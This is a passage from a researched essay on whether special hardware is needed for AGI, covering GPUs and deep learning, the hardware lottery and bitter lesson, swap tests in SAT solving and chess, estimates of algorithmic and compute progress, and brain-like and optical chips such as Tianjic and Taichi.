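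The comparison shows that this kind of learning does not need GPUs, since ordinary processors had already done it. It does support the claim that GPUs made the experiment affordable sooner for some laboratories. Google could afford to run it with or without them. For a laboratory with $20,000 to spend, GPUs brought the experiment forward by about a decade, assuming that the price of ordinary computing halves every two years, at which rate a 50-fold gap takes about 11 years to close.

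In 2013, Coates and colleagues then used all 16 servers to train a network with 11.2 billion weights, six times as many as the smaller network had. Its best face neuron scored 86.5%, slightly worse than the smaller network's, and the score of its best cat neuron was 69.4%, down from 73.0%. They concluded that nobody had yet found the combination of algorithm and model design that would make good use of networks so large. Later researchers found ways to do so.

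### Who saw it coming

Some people foresaw the use of GPUs for neural networks well before 2012, and they made much smaller claims than the builders of thinking machines. Microsoft applied for a patent on the idea, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard's *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, with a priority date of 9 December 2003. In their 2005 paper, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, the three inventors wrote that building dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". GPUs were already in every PC. Their small two-layer network ran a little over three times as fast on a GPU as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

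That sentence is a fair summary of what happened to the Connection Machine and the CAM-Brain Machine. It led to a forecast of a speed-up, which was accompanied by a measurement and did not mention general intelligence. Ian Buck, the second author, went to Nvidia and led the development of CUDA. ACM SIGGRAPH's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (2026) explains that before CUDA appeared in 2006, programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, many people were sceptical when Nvidia announced it.

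In 2009 Raina and colleagues made the bolder claim that GPUs could "revolutionize" the uses of deep unsupervised learning. They were right about the chips but only partly right about the method, since AlexNet, which set off the boom, learned from labelled pictures. AlexNet's creators predicted that faster GPUs and bigger data sets alone would improve their results. This held up well for image recognition, although later winners of the ImageNet competition also changed the model design.

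In the early 1980s, researchers were already arguing from biology that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware. Hooker cites their essays, which appeared in a collection edited by Hinton and James Anderson. They identified the right property some twenty years before hardware that had it became cheap. But Hillis and the Fifth Generation's designers also wanted massive parallelism, and it didn't bring them the AI they expected.

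The GPU is a single case, and it gets attention because it succeeded, so it isn't enough to show that modest forecasts about mass-market chips are more trustworthy than others. A fair test would have to include forgotten proposals to run AI on other cheap consumer hardware.

### Do chips decide which ideas win?

Hooker attributes the long neglect of neural networks to what she calls the hardware lottery, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the pieces of deep learning by 1989, including backpropagation (the method for training several layers at once) and convolutional networks (the kind AlexNet used), but deep learning was not widely accepted until more than twenty years later. Hooker blames this delay largely on conventional processors, which handle matrix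 multiplication badly, and calls the arrival of GPUs a "hardware fluke".

Software probably also helped logic-based AI stay popular. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, which were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. This made logic-based AI easier to work on.

Hooker exaggerates in writing that training networks with many layers on conventional processors "simply wasn't possible", since Le and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on them. It was impossible in practice in the 1990s because processors of every kind were too slow. The large collections of labelled photographs also didn't exist then. Without GPUs, deep learning would probably still have succeeded, but later and at greater expense.

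Hooker gives capsule networks as a current example of an idea that may be held back by existing hardware. They group neurons into "capsules", which are meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, so that the network can recognise the object from a new angle. The capsules exchange information in a way that doesn't reduce neatly to large matrix multiplications. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but Paul Barham and Michael Isard found in a 2019 paper that the networks perform very badly on GPUs and similar chips. It is hard to know whether they would have outperformed conventional designs on a chip made for them. Hooker acknowledges that this kind of claim is hard to test, and estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million.

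*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to today's language models, nearly all of which are transformers, a design from 2017. The paper warns that chips tuned for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts with a garbled passage and repeatedly refines it. Text diffusion is a weak example because it works on many words at once, which GPUs do well. The transformer is a better example because its inventors adopted it partly to avoid a problem with earlier language designs, which had to read a sentence one word after another and left most of a GPU idle. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

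*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also direct the design of hardware. It recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would help create a market for the chips. Google did something similar internally when it designed its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), around the matrix multiplications its neural networks needed. This works best for methods that already make money, so a company will build a chip for transformers much more readily than for capsule networks.

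Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explains the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) without giving the type of chip any special role. He argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then overtook those methods by using more computation and even less built-in knowledge.

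If Sutton is right, it does not matter what hardware supplies the computation as long as it is cheap, which undermines claims that AGI requires a particular kind of hardware. His argument also counts against one common reason for building brain-like chips, the belief that a machine must work as a mind does, since Sutton thinks that building in "how we think we think" eventually holds research back. A brain-like chip that made learning cheaper would still fit his argument.

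The lesson has exceptions, or at least conditions. Convolution builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, and Sutton accepts that assumption. The 11-billion-weight network shows that extra computation can be wasted until, in Sutton's words, "a means [is] found to put it to good use". The examples are also all successes, chosen in hindsight.

Hooker and Sutton can both be right. Methods that can use more computation tend to win, and the available chips help determine which methods those are. Hooker and Sutton would disagree about the result of an experiment that nobody has run, in which two learning methods get the same budget and each runs on a chip designed for it. If the methods ranked differently than they do on the chips now available, the earlier ranking would have depended on the hardware.

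The hardware lottery is probably the best argument available to anyone promoting a new kind of AI chip. Researchers develop their methods on GPUs, so methods that would suit the new chip get little attention and may look worse than they are. This weakens the evidence against such chips but isn't evidence for them, because a method that does badly on GPUs may simply be bad.

### Necessity claims and working systems

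Conventional chips now run programs that can do several things people once expected only from special hardware, or from no machine at all. The Fifth Generation project aimed to build machines that could converse and respond to speech, and ordinary phone apps now do both. Chatbots can write a sonnet and defend their choice of words, as Turing imagined in his reply to Jefferson, though that doesn't show what, if anything, they feel.

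The driverless cars that Versace and Chandler cited as a failure have also improved. By 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco, without using brain-like chips or memristors to drive.

Mathematics provides a more controlled test. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It worked from the official problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit, and the contest's coordinators marked its proofs. AI systems have advanced further since then.

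Developers' own reports also show that no single make of chip is necessary.

| Developer | Model | Chips used for training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Google's TPUs |
| Amazon | Nova (2024) | Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra (2025) | 8,192 Huawei Ascend chips |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2025 that it used Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Their designs differ significantly. Google's TPU, for example, passes numbers directly from one multiplier to the next across a large grid, so it accesses memory less often than a conventional processor would. Such features support Versace and Chandler's view that data should stay close to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

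All four kinds of chip do essentially the same job, multiplying large matrices very fast, and developers choose model designs that suit it. The AI systems that run on them are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent experiments would be. They do show that advanced AI doesn't need Nvidia's GPUs and that a great deal of general ability is possible without brain-like hardware. No one yet knows whether the remaining abilities need different hardware.

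### The reply that these systems aren't AGI

Defenders of a necessity claim can reply that none of these systems is AGI, and many experts would agree. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles and co-founded the ARC Prize to reward progress on them, warned that passing the test did not amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. Later models have done better, and the ARC Prize has introduced harder tests.

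In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of those asked, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The majority is large, though the answers predate much of the recent progress and few respondents worked at the companies doing most of the scaling.

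The survey's question was about approaches, however, and a respondent could consistently expect that AGI needs new methods and that those methods will run on GPUs. One test of whether an objection is to methods or to hardware is whether running the same program on different chips would answer it.

The best-known critics of today's AI systems propose alternatives that wouldn't need a new kind of hardware. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that neural networks need to be combined with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Conventional processors run such programs very well, so if Marcus is right, AGI may rely more on them than today's AI does. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the 1980s, doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He wants machines that learn an internal model of the world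 and use it to predict the results of their actions. His team at Meta trained early versions of these systems on GPUs.

Hooker's doubts are closer to an objection about hardware. She notes that brains learn from far fewer labelled examples than neural networks, adjust their connections locally instead of through updates to the whole network, and keep old skills while learning new ones. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new data. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which suggests that lasting learning was still a weakness in 2025. But these are mainly differences of method, so if biologists worked out the brain's learning rule, programmers could soon try it on GPUs.

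A learning rule could run far too slowly on GPUs if it needed constant small changes to scattered connections, which GPUs handle badly. Hooker suggests that matching human intelligence with ever larger networks could also be prohibitively expensive, and compares it to building a ladder to the moon. This is an objection to the hardware itself, and it can be tested because it implies that another machine could do the same work for much less money.

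A critic can also have good reasons for rejecting a test after machines pass it. The machines may have seen the answers during training, or the test may have measured something narrower than people thought. Chollet has dealt with this problem by saying in advance what would change his mind. He says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This lets him keep writing new puzzles while accepting that he may run out of them.

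The reply becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders drop each test once a machine passes it and never say which result they would accept. The same is true if they define "real" intelligence so that only hardware X can have it, or appeal to a kind of understanding that has no effect on behaviour.

People who predict that GPUs will produce artificial general intelligence can also make their claim untestable, by saying after every failure that the next model just needs more computation. To make it testable, they would have to name a task, a budget and a date. A defender of brain-like chips who predicts that conventional hardware will fail would have to do the same.

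## How much of AI progress came from better hardware

Chips and methods improved over the same decades that budgets grew, so it is hard to tell how much of AI's progress came from each. The answer matters for any claim that a new chip will speed up AI. If better chips produced most of the past gains, a much better chip should bring large gains again, but if they produced only a small part, the chip's promoters need to explain why the new one would do more.

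One way to separate the effect of better hardware from that of better programs is a swap test. An experimenter runs old programs on a new computer and new programs on an old computer, and sees which combination does better.

### Logic problems on a 1999 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a swap test on the satisfiability problem (SAT) in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver checks whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. Researchers have held competitions for these programs since 1992 and still use a file format from 1993, so old and new solvers can run on the same problems.

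The old computer was a Pentium III from 1999 and the new one a Xeon server bought in 2019. Three solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem on a set of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new one by 94 problems solved to 80. The two sides tie at 124 if a problem counts as solved when any of a side's three solvers solved it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

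The table also shows that hardware's share of the credit depends on the order in which the improvements are counted. The new computer alone adds 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone add 41, but the two together add 138, so about half of the improvement needed both. If the hardware is counted first, it gets credit for 27 of the 138 (20%). If it is counted last, it gets credit for 97 (70%).

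Part of the reason is that programmers write for the machines they have. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer. On the old one it solved only 77, fewer than the two other new solvers did. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers had tuned it to modern hardware. Grasp, a solver from 1996, gained almost nothing from two decades of faster chips, solving 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one.

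The test also did not use the new computer's full capacity. To keep the comparison fair, the team limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory and left out solvers that use several processors at once. They warn that other problems or solvers could give a different result.

### Chess

Elo ratings measure chess skill on a finer scale than a count of solved problems. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about three-quarters of the points in their games. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, tested how slow a computer could be and still let a modern program, Stockfish 8, play as well as Garry Kasparov. It simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and concluded that a PC from 1994 would be fast enough.

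A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the same blogger used measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors and moved the date to 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov using 480 special chess chips. PC programs didn't actually reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so better programming was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

Faster hardware helped the chess program Stockfish less when the machine was already fast. Halving the computation from 17 million positions a move lowered its rating by 14 Elo points, while halving it from 8,500 positions lowered it by 335.

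The blogger also tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. An old program called Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 of its games against modern Stockfish, so the results couldn't show how much weaker it was. Stockfish 3, from 2013, was a closer match for Stockfish 13, from 2021, but needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Over the same eight years, processors available for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast.

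Counted in doublings, hardware supplied about 38% of the progress in the post's comparison. The faster computer gave a factor of 8, or three doublings, and the better program gave a factor of 32, or five doublings, for a total factor of 256. The post instead credits hardware with 30% to 50%, because an eightfold increase in speed closed that much of the gap between the two programs. But that gap was measured on equal machines, so it includes only the gain from better programming. The tests used only very fast games, and longer ones might give a different figure.

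Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute much more of the progress to computing power. They compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

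The two approaches give similar estimates of the effect of speed, since the Stockfish test implies about 209 points for a tenfold increase. They differ in how much of the progress they attribute to hardware. Later chess programs had both faster machines and better methods, so a correlation between computing power and playing strength can also include the effect of the methods. It also counts computing power that came from buying a bigger machine rather than from a better chip. Thompson and colleagues do show that steady improvement took exponentially more computation, both in chess and in Go, weather forecasting and other fields.

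### Better methods for language models

A 1999 PC can't train a modern language model in any reasonable time, so researchers estimate algorithmic progress from published results instead. The usual method has three steps:

1. Collect models from different years, with the size of each, the amount of text it trained on, and how well it predicts the next word of a standard text.
2. Fit a formula in which errors fall as models and their training data grow, and in which the same size and data count for more each year.
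3. Convert the effect of each passing year into computation, to find how much less of it a later model needs for the same score.

Analysts often multiply this gain by the growth in actual computation and call the result effective compute. For example, if a model is trained with twice the computation, using methods that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute is four times as large (METR, 2025).

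*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It found that the computation needed for a given result had halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Combining ten versions of the paper's formula that fitted the data well widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

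By late 2025, other researchers had arrived at lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to reconstruct the history of algorithmic progress and could account for a smaller total gain. They also report Whitfill's criticism that developers with better methods also tended to use more computation. Correcting for this may cut the 2024 estimate by about a factor of ten.

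| Estimate | Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Whitfill's correction | About 2,200-fold | 2.0-fold |

The last column shows the yearly rate if each total is spread evenly over eleven years. The totals differ by a factor of ten, but the yearly rates are fairly close, and all three are within the range that Ho and colleagues gave in 2024. None of the three covers the later practice of letting models reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this practice was worth another tenfold increase in training compute, though such models cost much more to run.

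### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues began by replacing the improvements in a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computation needed by less than half. Some also overlapped. The separate gains, including the gain from adopting the transformer, multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

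Next they trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with computation, from about 8-fold for an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 budgets, about 10^22 FLOP, gives an advantage of 352-fold.

Besides the transformer, Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra computation mainly for larger models. Two years later, researchers training a model called Chinchilla found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. By 2023 this correction gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the correction and the transformer together made up 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

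An invented example shows why such gains make it impossible to divide progress into separate contributions from hardware and methods. Suppose that at a budget of 10^16 FLOP, a new method matches what the old one would achieve with 10 times the computation, and that this advantage grows tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in the budget. A developer moves from the old method at 10^16 FLOP to the new one at 10^20. The result matches what the old method would achieve with 10^22 FLOP, a millionfold gain. More computation alone would have given a factor of 10,000, and the new method alone a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 10 appears only when the developer has both, and as with the SAT solvers, there is no more reason to credit it to hardware than to methods.

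The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Developers spend more on each successive model but invent nothing new. The models' efficiency still appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because mixture of experts is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

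For small training runs, better hardware may have mattered more than better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods brought perhaps a 20-fold gain over about a decade for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of what GPT-3 took. Moore's law alone would give a 32-fold gain in ten years.

The large numbers are much less certain than the small ones. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the 352-fold figure extends their trend to models trained with far more compute. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The team did not test the effect of training data quality, which other studies suggest contributed up to a factor of three.

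If the finding holds, cheap computation helps AI both directly and by allowing better methods to produce gains. That strengthens the case for better chips in general, but not for any unusual kind of chip, because a larger number of ordinary ones would have the same effect.

### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

The computation used to train the leading models has grown about fourfold a year, but much of that growth came from using more chips and training for longer, not from better chips. Training compute is the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimated how fast each of these has grown for leading models since 2018.

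Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add up. Each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 0.344 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65 | 1.294 | 100% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Epoch AI's direct estimate of the growth in training compute is slightly higher, at 4.17-fold a year, because some models lack data on one or more factors. Among the five largest models at any time, the share from buying more chips rises to nearly half.

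So faster chips supplied about a quarter of the growth. That estimate may be too high, because buyers care about speed per dollar. If chip prices rose by 10% a year, speed per dollar would grow only 1.28-fold a year. The share of growth from better chips would fall to 19%, and the share from higher spending would rise to 48%.

More recent figures also suggest that computing has grown mostly because of spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a dollar buys 1.41 times as much computing each year as the year before, better chips account for about 20% of the growth in Anthropic's computing and 24% of OpenAI's. These budgets include running models as well as training them.

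Training runs can't keep getting longer. If their length grew 1.53-fold a year, three-month runs would become year-long runs in just over three years, and runs longer than a year are unlikely, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If runs stopped getting longer and the other current trends continued, training compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year. The share of that growth from faster chips would rise to 40%, but total progress would probably be slower.

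Faster chips account for an even smaller share of growth once better methods are counted. They supply about 17% of the growth in effective compute if methods improve 2.1-fold a year, and about 15% if methods improve 2.7-fold. These estimates are rough because they assume that the gains from methods don't depend on scale.

Chips were important even though their share was small. At 1.41-fold a year, they become almost 16 times as fast in eight years. If chips hadn't become faster since 2018, a developer would now need nearly 16 times as many of them to train the same model in the same time.

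### What AI researchers think

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences how much AI progress depended on cheaper hardware. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, from about 4,300 invitations. AI Impacts told respondents that computing had become 20 times cheaper over a number of years, and asked them to imagine that "the cost of computing hardware had fallen by only a factor of 5", which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. It then asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" Other questions asked about the effect of halving a different input over the past decade.

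| Imagined change | Median answer: less progress by |
|---|---|
| Hardware 5 times cheaper instead of 20 | 60% |
| Half the work on training data | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the research effort | 25% |

These answers add up to 220%, so they can't be read as shares of the credit. Respondents evidently thought that the inputs depend on one another. The imagined changes also differ in size. Making hardware four times as expensive cuts the computing a budget can buy to a quarter, while halving the funding cuts it only to half. This difference may explain some of hardware's lead.

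The 60% figure is much higher than the growth rates would suggest. If chips improve 1.41-fold a year, a 20-fold fall in cost takes about 8.7 years. At recent rates, effective compute grows by a factor of tens of millions in that time, and more expensive hardware would divide it by four. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, that means only about 8% less progress. Respondents may have assumed that more expensive hardware would also have discouraged investment and slowed the discovery of new methods, effects this calculation leaves out. The recent rates also include a spending boom that had barely begun during much of the period respondents had in mind.

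AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Respondents again thought slower hardware improvement would have reduced progress the most, but this time they ranked algorithms near the bottom, alongside research effort. Unusually many answered exactly 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

The wording of a survey question can change the answers a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues also point out that experts in AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers think hardware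 mattered than of how much it mattered.

### What a hardware-led jump would look like

All these measurements concern narrow results, such as solved formulas, chess ratings and errors in predicting text. A chip could halve the cost of every one of them without bringing machines any closer to the abilities they lack. Swap tests are also biased, because they can include only programs that run on both machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that a neural-network chess program lost more strength on slow processors than Stockfish did. When new hardware makes a new kind of program practical, as GPUs did for deep learning, a test restricted to programs that suit the old machine will miss the new hardware's main benefit.

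Hardware's past share of growth also doesn't limit how much a new device could contribute. Faster chips supplied about a quarter of the growth in training compute because they improved 1.41-fold a year while the other two factors grew faster. If a new device made chips ten times as fast in a single year and the other two factors grew as before, chips would supply 71% of that year's growth.

An improvement of that size would be easy to see, since ordinary chips take almost seven years to become ten times as fast. It would leave several traces:

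- The cost of training a fixed program to a fixed score would drop suddenly for people who had the device and stay on trend for everyone else.
- Developers who used it would get better results without spending more.
- The improvement would show up in many different tests at about the same time.

A sudden gain on one test is poor evidence of better hardware. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how language models abruptly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. A surge in the world's total computing power, such as the 2023 surge mentioned in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, isn't enough to show that hardware improved either, because companies can cause one by buying more existing chips.

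Analysts would also have to measure more than arithmetic capacity. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. A device that moved data faster without doing more arithmetic could be very useful but hardly change a count of FLOP/s.

On a graph with a logarithmic scale, a single improvement would raise the line without changing its slope, and ordinary chips would reach the same level some years later. A technology that kept improving faster than ordinary chips would make the line steeper, and its lead would keep growing. A steeper line would be much stronger support for a claim that the new hardware will bring AGI sooner, but confirming the change in slope would take several years of data.

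The clearest past example of a gain from better hardware is the repeat of Google's face-detection experiment on GPUs, which may have cut the cost about 50-fold. A gain of only twofold from a new device would be hard to find in industry-wide figures, because ordinary chips improve that much in two years. To detect it, somebody would have to run the same task on the new device and an ordinary chip and compare the time, energy and cost.

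## Tests of brain-like, analogue and optical chips against ordinary ones

Most makers of unusual AI chips claim only that their devices use less energy, but a few have put "artificial general intelligence" in the titles of their papers. Two of the best-known of these papers came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, one in Nature and one in Science. Both report real advances in chip design but don't test for general intelligence.

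### Two titles that promise AGI

In *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, Pei, Deng and colleagues (2019) argue that progress towards AGI is slowed because researchers who approach it through neuroscience and those who approach it through computer science need different hardware for their programs. The Tianjic chip runs both kinds of program. Their claim is about speed, and they end the paper by hoping that the findings will "accelerate the development of AGI".

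The Tianjic chip has about 40,000 artificial neurons and 10 million synapses on 14 square millimetres. It controlled a riderless bicycle that followed a running person, responded to spoken commands, steered round obstacles and kept its balance. It used five small networks. One detected people and obstacles in greyscale images of 70 by 70 pixels, and three others tracked the person, recognised six voice commands and kept the bicycle upright. The fifth switched between five modes, such as following someone and avoiding an obstacle.

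The team had trained the networks before the ride. The balance network learned by copying conventional controllers that engineers had already tuned, so balancing the bicycle did not require a brain-like chip. The demonstration showed that one small chip could run several different networks at once on about 0.4 watts, which is valuable in a robot. MIT Technology Review's *This autonomous bicycle shows China's rising AI chip expertise* called the suggestion that such a design might lead to more general AI "a bit bold".

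In a separate comparison, Pei and colleagues ran standard test networks on Tianjic and on an Nvidia Titan Xp GPU. Tianjic handled 1.6 to about 100 times as many inputs per second and was 12 to about 10,000 times as energy-efficient. The GPU worked on one input at a time, which wastes most of its capacity, though a robot would have to use it that way too. The larger networks didn't fit on the Tianjic chip, so the team simulated them. They extrapolated the power from measurements of a single chip and didn't account for moving data between chips.

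The second chip, Taichi, computes with light. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence*, say they designed it to support "modern AGIs". They evidently mean today's large AI models, since nobody has a blueprint for an AGI system, as Live Science pointed out in its report on the chip. Tsinghua University's announcement, which has the same title as the paper, uses "AGI tasks" to mean sorting images into many categories and generating music and pictures.

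The optical chip Taichi sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 categories with 91.89% accuracy, and photographs into 100 categories with 87.74% accuracy. These results are impressive for an optical chip, but the neural network AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories in 2012, using two gaming graphics cards.

The 160 in the title is Taichi's efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). The university says this makes it up to 100 or even 1,000 times as efficient as current AI chips. But *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives 5.65 TOPS/W for the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, which would make Taichi about 28 times as efficient. Even that comparison favours Taichi, because its figure is for the optical chip alone, while the H100's is based on the 700 watts drawn by a complete module with its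 memory. According to Live Science, the main comparisons in the Taichi paper were with other optical chips. Taichi's network had 13.96 million neurons, and the next largest had 1.47 million.

Chen and Shen (2024) write in *Large-scale distributed diffractive-interference hybrid photonic chiplets* that one Taichi unit has 4,256 neurons, of which only 3.8%, or about 160, are adjustable. (Shen runs a company that makes optical chips, and both are enthusiastic about Taichi.) A network of 13.96 million neurons is therefore equivalent to about 3,300 units, each solving a small piece of the problem.

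### How the chips compute and where they lose energy

A neuron on a spiking chip keeps a running total. Each incoming spike adds the weight of the connection it arrives on, and a little of the total leaks away at every time step. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends its own spike and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1, a tenth of the total leaks away at each step, and spikes with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 arrive at successive time steps. The total rises to 0.5, then to 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85, then to 0.765 + 0.5 = 1.265, and the neuron fires. The chip can often add weights without multiplying anything, and it does almost no work where there are no spikes.

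But a single spike carries very little information. Representing a number between 0 and 255 by counting spikes takes up to 255 time steps, and using fewer makes the number less precise. In a test with handwritten digits, the fully brain-like version of Tianjic, which used only spikes, was right 84.98% of the time. When one layer passed on precise numbers instead, accuracy rose to 96.48% and power use rose by only 2%.

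In-memory analogue chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, such as a memristor, where two wires cross. The chip applies a voltage to each row. The current through each device equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in a column add up in the shared wire. For example, 0.2 volts across 30 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across 50 microsiemens give 6 + 5 = 11 microamps. The circuit does these two multiplications and the addition without fetching weights from memory.

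The rest of the computer works with digital numbers, so an analogue chip needs converters to turn them into voltages and to turn the resulting currents back into numbers. The analogue devices also differ from one another, and their conductances drift. Engineers can recalibrate them or train the network to tolerate errors, but greater precision takes more energy. IBM's HERMES research chip reaches 9.76 TOPS/W in a fast, imprecise mode and only 2.48 when it reads its weights more precisely. The H100 falls between the two at 5.65, but it has the advantage of a much newer manufacturing process.

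Memory size is another obstacle. In their review, Katti and colleagues favour the ferroelectric diode, a memory device that Jariwala helps to develop. The largest array they describe has 128 rows and 128 columns, or 16,384 devices. At one weight per device, a language model with 370 million weights, very small by current standards, would need more than 22,000 such arrays.

Optical chips represent numbers by the strength and timing of light waves. They split and recombine beams, which reinforce or cancel each other depending on whether their waves are in step. Engineers adjust the delays to control how much each input contributes to each output, so the chip computes a set of weighted sums as light passes through it. The Taichi chip places a small adjustable grid of this kind between two patterned regions where light spreads out and overlaps. Those regions process a lot of data with almost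 no power, but their patterns are fixed.

Optical chips also need converters, because data arrives and leaves as electricity. Besides weighted sums, a neural network needs a nonlinear step between layers, such as setting negative numbers to zero. This is hard to do with light, because beams barely affect one another at low power. In a survey of brain-inspired computing, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) name this as a fundamental difficulty, along with the lack of compact optical memory. Chen and Shen say that noise grows exponentially when designers simply enlarge existing optical designs, which is why Taichi is wide and shallow. Its designers use a binary code to split up a problem. For instance, eleven yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of 1,623 categories, because 2^11 is 2,048.

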